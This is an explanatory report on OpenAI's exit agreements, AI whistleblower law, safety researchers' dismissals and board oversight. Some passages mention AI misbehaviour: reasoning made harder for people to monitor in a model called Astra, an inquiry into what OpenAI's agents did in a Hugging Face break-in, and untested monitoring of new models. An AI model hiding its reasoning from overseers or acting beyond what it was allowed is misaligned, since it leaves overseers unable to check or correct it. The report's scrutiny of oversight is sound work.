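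A separate clause protected OpenAI's confidential information, which it defined to include policies, operational procedures, staffing and practices. Read literally, the clause could cover how many days testers had with a model. If a former employee broke any of these promises, OpenAI could take back the units and recover its legal costs. In return, the employee kept the vested units and received nothing else.

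The release did let former employees give information to state and federal agencies. It made no such exception for journalists or outside researchers.

Some people had far less than 60 days to decide. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them and was refused. When another wanted two more weeks, OpenAI said, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity."

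When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and said he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales where staff of a private company can sell their equity. He would keep his units but might be unable to sell them for years. The holding company's agreement supported this threat because it let the manager decide who could take part in a sale.

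The agreement also let the company buy back a former employee's units at any time for what it called fair market value. The company could remove a holder and cancel their units if it decided in good faith that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. A company could easily apply those words to a public critic.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI after losing confidence in its approach to safety, refused to sign the exit agreement. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Because he had not promised secrecy, he could confirm publicly that he had given up equity to avoid signing.

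*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. Asked whether it was, the spokesperson said, "This statement reflects reality."

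If the statement is accurate, Kokotajlo kept his units. But the statement is a poor defence of the threat, because a company may never have to carry out a threat that nearly everyone gives in to.

Within a week, OpenAI said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had signed, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage them. It told Vox that former staff could sell equity at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. That statement left open whether OpenAI might exclude someone from equity sales for criticising the company.

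Some observers doubted that the release had reached everyone. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post about the hundreds of people who might have signed the agreements, noted that few had publicly confirmed their release. But people who are free to speak often have no reason to announce it. By April 2025, twelve former employees felt free enough to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

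### Did Sam Altman know?

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI's exit papers should never have contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Four days later, Vox published documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe.

| Document | What it said about vested equity | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
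| Holding company's agreement, April 2023 | The company cancels it unless the person signs a release within 60 days | Sam Altman, three times |
| Exit letter, 2024 | The person must sign a release within 60 days to keep it | Jason Kwon, general counsel, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| General release, 2024 | The person keeps it in return for signing | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

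Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggest Altman did know. His signatures show only that he had the chance to know. The clause about cancelling units is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement. It mentions a release of claims but does not mention criticism, so even a careful reader would not have learned from it that OpenAI was using vested equity to silence people. This helps Altman only a little, because he denied knowing about the cancellation of equity, which the clause does provide for.

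To count as willfully blind, Altman would have to have thought it highly probable that OpenAI was threatening departing staff and deliberately avoided confirming it. He could have checked in minutes by asking for a copy of the exit papers. But nobody has publicly described warning him about them before spring 2024, or him refusing to look. He had some motive to stay ignorant, since he could then deny responsibility if the terms became public. But the company gained far more from former employees' silence, whether or not he knew about the terms.

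Two explanations fit the evidence better than willful blindness. Altman may have signed what his lawyers gave him without reading it and left departures to others, which would be careless, especially in a chief executive who was asking the public to trust his company. Or he may have read the clause or had a lawyer explain it to him, in which case he knew of the power to cancel equity and his denial was at best misleading. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity is "egregious and unusual," and lawyers often point out unusual terms to the person signing.

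Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, favours the second explanation. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), he said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice and how involved he was in it. A formal declaration carries weight, but Markov had joined Anthropic, a competitor. An employee would also know more about what Altman told staff than about what Altman had read a year earlier.

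Kwon's position is harder to defend than Altman's. Kwon told staff in a message that the provision had existed since 2019, that the team had caught it only about a month before, and that the delay was his fault. Yet he had signed a letter that plainly stated the condition. A reader, particularly a general counsel, is less likely to overlook the main condition in a short letter than a clause on page 51. Perhaps Kwon meant that the team had only recently recognised the provision as a problem, but in that case OpenAI's lawyers had known about it all along.

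Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have entered the holding company's papers without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized in response but did not answer the question.

### Did the agreements keep OpenAI's leaders ignorant too?

The nondisparagement clause covered statements to third parties, so a former employee could still write to Altman or the board about a dangerous model without breaking it. Although the clause stopped information from leaving OpenAI, it did not directly keep that information from the company's leaders, who are accused of not wanting to know.

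The agreements could have kept leaders ignorant of safety problems indirectly, if current employees had also become afraid to speak. But many employees did not know about the terms until they resigned, which limited this effect. After May 2024 they did know, and some may have concluded that OpenAI punished critics, although by then the company was withdrawing the terms. To show that the agreements kept leaders ignorant, an accuser would need to find a current employee who held back a warning because of them.

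Leaders may also have felt less pressure to investigate, because a manager can more easily ignore an internal complaint if the person who made it can never repeat it to a reporter.

The agreements fit concealment better than avoidance, but imperfectly, because concealment requires a known hazard. The clause forbade all damaging criticism, whether or not it concerned safety, and Kwon dated the equity provision to 2019, long before the models that worried these employees. The clause would have hidden any danger a former employee knew about, but OpenAI probably did not write it to hide a particular one.

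Outsiders could also no longer draw conclusions from silence. Suppose ten worried people leave a safety team, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of speaking out. The chance that all ten stay silent is about 0.1 percent, so silence would be good evidence that at least some were not worried. If the threat to their equity lowers each person's chance of speaking out to 5 percent, the chance that all ten stay silent rises to about 60 percent, and their silence is weak evidence of what they think. The ban on mentioning the agreement made this worse, because outsiders did not know to discount the silence.

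### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and forbids companies to impede people who want to report possible violations to it. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers, which referred to a formal complaint they had already filed. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), they wanted the SEC to investigate the old agreements and check that OpenAI's changes complied with SEC rules.

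OpenAI's leaked release partly supports this complaint. It expressly allowed people to give information to any federal agency, which counts strongly against the charge that it forbade them to contact the SEC. But it also required them to give up any money they might recover if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. The SEC pays awards to people whose tips lead to large penalties. A lawyer could argue that these awards don't come from a claim on the employee's behalf, but a former employee might well have thought the clause waived them.

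Senator Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling reports to regulators. The SEC has not announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. It normally keeps investigations confidential, so it may have found no violation or never investigated.

### Anthropic's own terms

Anthropic also used such clauses. In July 2024, after former employees' agreements were discussed online, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put nondisparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, two weeks after the revelations about OpenAI.

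McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity. If so, an employee who refused to sign would have given up only severance, whereas OpenAI threatened people with the loss of equity they had already earned.

Some of Anthropic's agreements had also left people unsure whether they could mention the agreements at all. McCandlish said he regretted this and that anyone who had signed was free to say so. He also promised that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. This promise was narrower than OpenAI's release, since former employees with other complaints might still have been bound, and safety concerns are often hard to separate from other complaints.

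### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI, including four who were still there and signed anonymously. The other two came from Google DeepMind. The letter asked developers to accept four principles:

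1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an expert independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise such concerns publicly, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

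The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them because those laws focus on illegal activity. If an engineer in 2024 believed that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, releasing it would probably still have been legal, so the engineer would have had no violation to report. Confidentiality agreements let such people complain only to the companies that might be ignoring the problem.

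OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. The hotline met only part of the second principle, because staff could use it to raise concerns with the company but not with a regulator or an independent organisation.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who later led its Mission Alignment team, objected to the letter in a public post. He supported some protection for whistleblowers, but argued that leaking a frontier developer's confidential information could be dangerous and that the letter would let safety staff do so whenever they saw fit. He preferred a narrower right to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material.

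The wording of the principles partly supports this objection. The third principle protects trade secrets, but the fourth does not mention them. Under the fourth, staff should remain free to take their concerns to the public until their company has an adequate anonymous process, but it does not specify who decides what is adequate. A worried researcher could publish details of a model that would be useful to a competitor or a criminal.

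However, under the letter's terms, staff should also avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and a company that builds good internal and regulatory channels can require them to use those first. Under Achiam's alternative, employees could often discuss risks only in general terms, because safety test results are often confidential, and they would have trouble convincing anyone.

The letter described no specific hazard or incident, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed this omission. The letter is therefore better evidence that employees felt unable to speak than of what they would have said.

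### Whom does the law protect now?

Congress has not yet passed a whistleblower law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not enforce a nondisclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report.

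If the bill had been law in 2024, it would have addressed much of the Right to Warn letter's complaint that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill would still leave several gaps. It protects reports of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond," so an employer could cite almost any response as a defence. It does not protect people who go to the public after official channels fail. It may also not cover researchers at outside evaluators, because they are not employees or contractors of the developer whose model they test.

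The bill's main remedies are reinstatement and double back pay. Gitau and colleagues want it to mention equity explicitly, because courts have not settled how such remedies apply to unvested equity. This matters in cases like OpenAI's, where the agreement threatened former employees' equity after their wages had ended.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft, also contains a section against retaliation. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, but the Senate's version had passed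 only in committee. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Under California's SB 53, any employee may now report to the authorities that a developer has broken the law, including SB 53's own rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. But according to LawAI, only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. A member of a safety team probably qualifies, but an engineer who discovers the same danger while building a product may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments.

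SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. The danger must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind listed in the law. So an employee who believes that a chatbot is driving individual teenagers to suicide cannot use this part of the law. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and can apply to a danger to one person.

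SB 53 protects reports to managers and government authorities but not to the press. A company that retaliates faces a state penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking the law's other rules. An employee's lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent, since a court can award damages and order the company to stop retaliating.

SB 53 may do more to keep leaders informed than to help people speak to outsiders. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger, send the person who reported it monthly updates, and give their directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses. Directors who receive these summaries will find it harder to claim later that nobody told them. The channel still depends on employees trusting it. LawAI points out that employees need only good faith to use it, but must have had "reasonable cause"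 for their concern to be protected from retaliation. An employee who anonymously reported a vague but correct suspicion could be identified and dismissed, and have no claim under SB 53.

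## Were researchers dismissed for raising or sharing safety concerns?

OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and three more, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. In both cases, the company accused those dismissed of mishandling confidential information, and they said they lost their jobs because of their work on safety or security. Both explanations can be true, because an employer may enforce a rule against a troublesome employee that it would not enforce against others.

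### The 2023 breach

Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI was about the theft of its secrets. Early in 2023, a hacker had already broken into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government and so saw no threat to national security. The breach became public in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two anonymous people familiar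 with it.

OpenAI's leaders did not hide the breach inside the company, but they kept it from everyone else for more than a year. Their reason for not calling the FBI is the weakest part of their account. They believed the hacker did not work for a foreign state, but they passed up the best chance to check, since the FBI is much better placed than a victim to find out. No public evidence suggests that they feared the answer, and they may only have wanted to avoid publicity.

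### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024. The blogger thezvi summarised it in *OpenAI #8* and warned that it was only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was badly protected against spies, especially Chinese ones, who he feared would steal its training methods or its model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a model. After what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board. He said human resources then gave him an official warning for sending it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

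Before dismissing Aschenbrenner, OpenAI questioned him about his views on security, his team's loyalty to the company, and his conduct when the board removed Altman in November 2023. A team also went through his communications. The main charge that resulted was that he had leaked a brainstorming document by sharing it with three outside researchers about six months earlier. He said that he had first removed anything confidential and that colleagues often shared such documents. OpenAI objected to a line in it about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028. It also accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not remember who had received the document, and faulted him for discussing AI policy with a think tank.

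The line about AGI is a poor reason to dismiss someone. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly gave the Superalignment team four years to solve its problem, so outsiders already knew the company was preparing for very capable AI by about 2027. The document may have revealed slightly more than the announcement, because a research deadline is not quite a forecast. But if this was the worst passage OpenAI found, the leak was minor.

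Aschenbrenner's most serious claim is that OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo. If so, the document gave the company grounds to discipline him, and the memo made the punishment more severe.

OpenAI did not respond until July 2024, when the New York Times reported the 2023 breach. A spokesperson said the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation." She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security, including the breach, which she said the company had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined.

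Aschenbrenner said the security incident happened after he wrote his memo as an employee, but OpenAI says the breach happened before he joined. The New York Times took his podcast remarks to refer to the 2023 breach. Either he was describing a second incident, which OpenAI has not disclosed, or one side has the order of events wrong.

Internal politics may also have contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, citing The Information, described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner had also declined to sign the letter in which most employees demanded that the board resign. He agreed that the board should go but wanted its replacement to be independent. OpenAI dismissed Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, at the same time, also over alleged leaks. Silicon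 UK noted that it was unclear what either man had supposedly leaked. Izmailov has no known link to the security memo, so the memo cannot easily explain his dismissal.

Aschenbrenner lost his job shortly before equity worth close to $1 million was due to vest. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed its exit papers, and he refused. He therefore had no payout to protect when he gave his account, but it still rests on his recollection of conversations that OpenAI has not described in detail.

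### The dismissals of October 2026

The later case began with a leak to The Information, which published an article on 1 September 2026 about a technique behind Astra that reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI set out to find the source. That month its security team called Korbak, Wang and Balesni into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI found disappearing messages turned on in their chats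 with him.

Contact with Greenblatt was not suspicious in itself, because he was one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was METR's technical contact for that inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on it. But OpenAI had agreed to answer questions about what its agents did, not about how it had designed Astra.

If the disappearing messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove their claims about whether the messages contained secrets. Fifteen states had demanded in August that OpenAI preserve all its records of the break-in, which gave the company a legitimate reason to object to disappearing messages, though it has not publicly given that reason.

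OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni on 1 October. A week later they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, in which they denied being The Information's source and argued that the article had damaged their own work. Two of them studied monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning, and all three wanted developers to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor. A leak about a competitor's secret technique could make such an agreement harder to reach. That is a plausible reason not to leak, though someone else with the same aims might have hoped that publicity would help.

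The three gave different accounts of what had happened to them:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. He said he heard the reason aloud but never received it in writing: it was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.
- Balesni said OpenAI dismissed him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been trying to get several companies to commit to preserving monitorability. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
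- Wang said the reason she received was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access to the account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak does not deny talking to METR, nor Balesni sharing material, nor Wang opening the email. They dispute whether OpenAI had authorised or tolerated these actions. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because her request to the IT department and her report to the executive would have left dated records.

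Korbak's case depends more on what the rules were. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time." This helps explain how a conscientious employee could break a rule without knowing it, and it also means that Korbak may have done so.

### What OpenAI has and has not explained

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the three researchers had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). "Accessing" fits the complaint about Wang, and "handling" fits those about the other two. After their letter appeared, the company responded in a post on X that it had acted after "a thorough investigation," as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*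 (2026).

The same post referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter," as The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid 'suspicious' exit claims* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no further detail, except to say that its work requires "a high degree of trust."

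*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, but that is not the same as denying what Korbak says he heard.

OpenAI has accused the researchers of something worse than they admit, but it has not identified the information, the recipient or the rule it says they broke. An employer can have good reasons not to publish such details, including the privacy of former staff, the risk of a lawsuit and the secrecy of the information, but it can still give each person a written explanation. Korbak says he did not receive one, and the three say OpenAI never asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board.

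The company had reason to worry about security that autumn. Free Press Journal notes that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. A company in that position might punish careless handling of secrets more severely than it had a few months earlier. This would explain why the researchers were suddenly dismissed for conduct they considered normal, but it would also be a reason to announce the stricter rule before enforcing it.

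### Two warnings from inside the company

Two days before the dismissals, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had received two other warnings. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the article, which The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI has since said that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

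The article did not prompt the investigation of the three researchers, which had begun weeks earlier. But if the article is accurate, it adds important context to the break-in, because executives had rejected a warning about monitoring before the on-call staff's misjudgement in June. Monitoring is a form of safety inquiry, so rejecting that warning comes closer to avoidance than the June decision does. But the reported motive was the schedule, and the executives may not have thought a serious incident likely. If the two employees kept their jobs, their case is also evidence against the claim that OpenAI dismisses anyone who complains.

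### How do the two cases compare?

| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Events beforehand | Sent a security memo to the board and received a warning for it | Worked with outside investigators and campaigned for monitorable models |
| Start of the investigation | Cause not public | A press article about Astra's design |
| OpenAI's stated reason | Leaking, and lack of candour about it | Accessing and mishandling sensitive information |
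| Detail given to the person | A particular document and a line in it | A spoken reason for Korbak, an opened email for Wang |
| Others who shared information | OpenAI also dismissed Izmailov; dozens of former colleagues reportedly called such sharing normal | Not publicly known |
| The subject afterwards | A former head of the National Security Agency joined the board in June 2024 | Four outside groups began assessments inside OpenAI in November 2026 |

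The order of events supports Aschenbrenner's claim of retaliation more than it supports the other three's. He says OpenAI was already displeased with him when it searched his communications and found a document he had shared months before. In 2026, the company started with an actual leak and then looked for the person responsible. An honest leak investigation would start that way, although it could still have turned into a search for reasons to remove people managers found inconvenient.

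OpenAI's stated charge against Aschenbrenner was specific enough for outsiders to assess and find weak. Its charge against the three researchers may be much stronger, but outsiders cannot tell.

OpenAI did not drop the subjects that the dismissed researchers had raised. About two months after dismissing Aschenbrenner, it gave a board seat to Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency. In 2026 the three asked OpenAI to honour Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments includes METR and Apollo Research, Balesni's former employer, which suggests that the company did not do so. It is less clear who now does Korbak's work on why Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor.

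### How a dismissal can keep a company ignorant

Managers may dismiss someone for a good reason and still learn less afterwards. The remaining employees see that a colleague who talked to outsiders has gone, but they often cannot see why. If they do not know what the company permits, they will avoid some conversations that it would have allowed.

If three people notice a fault in a model and each independently has an 80 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If a dismissal lowers each person's chance of reporting the fault to 50 percent, the chance that nobody reports it rises to 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. The true effect could be larger, because frightened colleagues tend to stay silent when others do.

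Outside evaluators also lose information when employees are afraid to speak freely. During the Hugging Face inquiry, METR's investigators had to point out gaps in the data OpenAI had given them. Employees can save investigators days of work by mentioning that other records exist, but they will answer only the questions they are asked if they fear that discussing METR is dangerous.

It is hard to judge how much more cautious the dismissals made other employees. Korbak and others said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned publicly that others could be next. The researchers had friends in the company, but they were also arguing their own case. They mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development, so open dissent was common before October. A sharp fall in the number of people willing to sign a similar petition would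 be better evidence of fear than the researchers' impression.

Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI had a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AI's risks. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Such influence could make staff cautious even if nobody was dismissed.

Leaks can also reduce safety inquiry. In his criticism of the Right to Warn letter, quoted by thezvi, Joshua Achiam described an unwritten bargain in which developers' leaders tolerate and even support staff who worry publicly about AI, provided that nobody shares confidential information. If safety researchers break that bargain, managers may stop telling them about new designs, and the people best able to spot a danger will be the last to hear of it. OpenAI would therefore have had a reason to punish a serious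 leak even if it cared only about safety. The same reasoning favours a clear written rule, because researchers need to know what they may not share.

### Telling retaliation from enforcement

Timing, the evidence people cite most often, is especially weak for safety staff. Raising concerns is their job, so almost any dismissal will come soon after one. In another disputed case, timing cannot establish why OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false," according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

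A comparison with other employees would be more informative. If two engineers sent the same redacted document to the same outside researcher, and only one had criticised the company, OpenAI would be enforcing a rule by dismissing both, but would need some other reason to dismiss only the critic. Aschenbrenner's claim that many colleagues shared similar documents is therefore relevant, but it would be stronger evidence if he showed that OpenAI knew about those cases and did nothing.

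Dozens of people may have known about Astra's design. If the security team examined everyone with access to the leaked details, it investigated the three researchers because of the leak. If it asked only known campaigners to unlock their phones, it probably chose its suspects partly for their views. Messages among the managers who dismissed the researchers could show whether they discussed the researchers' opinions and whether they considered a warning first.

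Even if someone broke a rule, it would still matter whether OpenAI would have dismissed them for the same breach had they never raised a concern. Aschenbrenner's recollection of what OpenAI told him bears directly on that question, so it is the most damaging evidence in either case and the evidence that most needs confirmation from a second witness.

Constantin reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's firing of three researchers, whom they called "apparent whistleblowers." They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. They requested answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does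 not appear to have published any.

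## Was OpenAI's board kept from learning about safety problems?

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and Aschenbrenner had sent his security memo to the board. Worried employees turn to directors because directors can overrule the chief executive. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss Sam Altman, as it briefly did that November, so if its members did not know about a safety problem, nobody with authority over him knew.

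Much of the evidence about what the board knew comes from a trial in Oakland in spring 2026, where several former directors and executives testified under oath. Elon Musk, a co-founder who owns the competing developer xAI, had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. The jury rejected his claims because he had filed them too late, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*, so it never decided whether Altman had misled anyone.

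According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former Columbia Law School dean who testified for Musk, said that a nonprofit's directors oversee the people who manage the organisation rather than managing it themselves, and that one of their main duties is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour and told him which facts to assume, so his testimony is a better guide to directors' duties than to events at OpenAI.

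Directors usually depend on the chief executive for information about the chief executive's own work. Tasha McCauley, who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, testified that by late 2023 "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

### ChatGPT and the safety processes

Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University, joined the board in 2021 and voted to remove Altman. In a May 2024 podcast interview, quoted in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said that the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she repeated this under oath.

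Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, supported her. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication," as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner had made the same claim two years before the trial. When Toner first made it, Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, criticized her without denying the claim, telling the podcast that OpenAI was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

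The directors probably learned of ChatGPT's launch late, but that does not show they missed a hazard. Neither Toner nor Zilis has said that Altman knew of a particular danger in ChatGPT and hid it. OpenAI already sold access to similar models, so its managers may not have thought the launch important enough to mention.

Toner also said on the podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked. At the trial, she testified more broadly that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*.

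Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had no general policy of keeping its board uninformed. Executives told the board about the 2023 theft of internal messages, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The more specific accusations concern one safety process, the Deployment Safety Board.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need approval?

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board, a review panel separate from OpenAI's board of directors. In a 2023 response to the British government, Microsoft said the two companies had set up the panel's procedures in 2021 and had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold went to the panel before its first release or before anyone built it into a product. Toner testified that the panel became "less slapdash" over time, though she still worried about its "fragility".

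OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, in November 2023. According to Toner, the panel had not reviewed the model, and Altman told the directors that it did not need a review.

Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, described a similar conversation. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the panel. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". The website AI Directory says she checked with the company's general counsel and sent the model through the panel anyway.

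If Toner and Murati both meant GPT-4 Turbo, they disagree about whether the panel reviewed it. Harrison Dupré does not name the model Murati was talking about, so it may have been a different one. Or Toner may have known only what Altman had told the directors and never heard that Murati had overruled him. In that case the panel did review the model, but the board was even worse informed than Toner thought.

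Altman could have been right that the rules did not require a review. Rules based on thresholds might reasonably exempt an update with no dangerous new abilities. But Murati complains that he attributed a decision to lawyers who had not made it, and misreading the rules would not explain that. Schizer told the jury that if Altman had released the model without review and falsely said none was required, a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe.

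TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a similar dispute, in which board members discovered that Altman had misrepresented which enhancements to GPT-4 had safety approval. The discovery is also evidence that the directors did not want to remain ignorant, because if they had, they would not have checked.

### Microsoft's test in India

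By then the directors had another reason to doubt what they were hearing. Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored."

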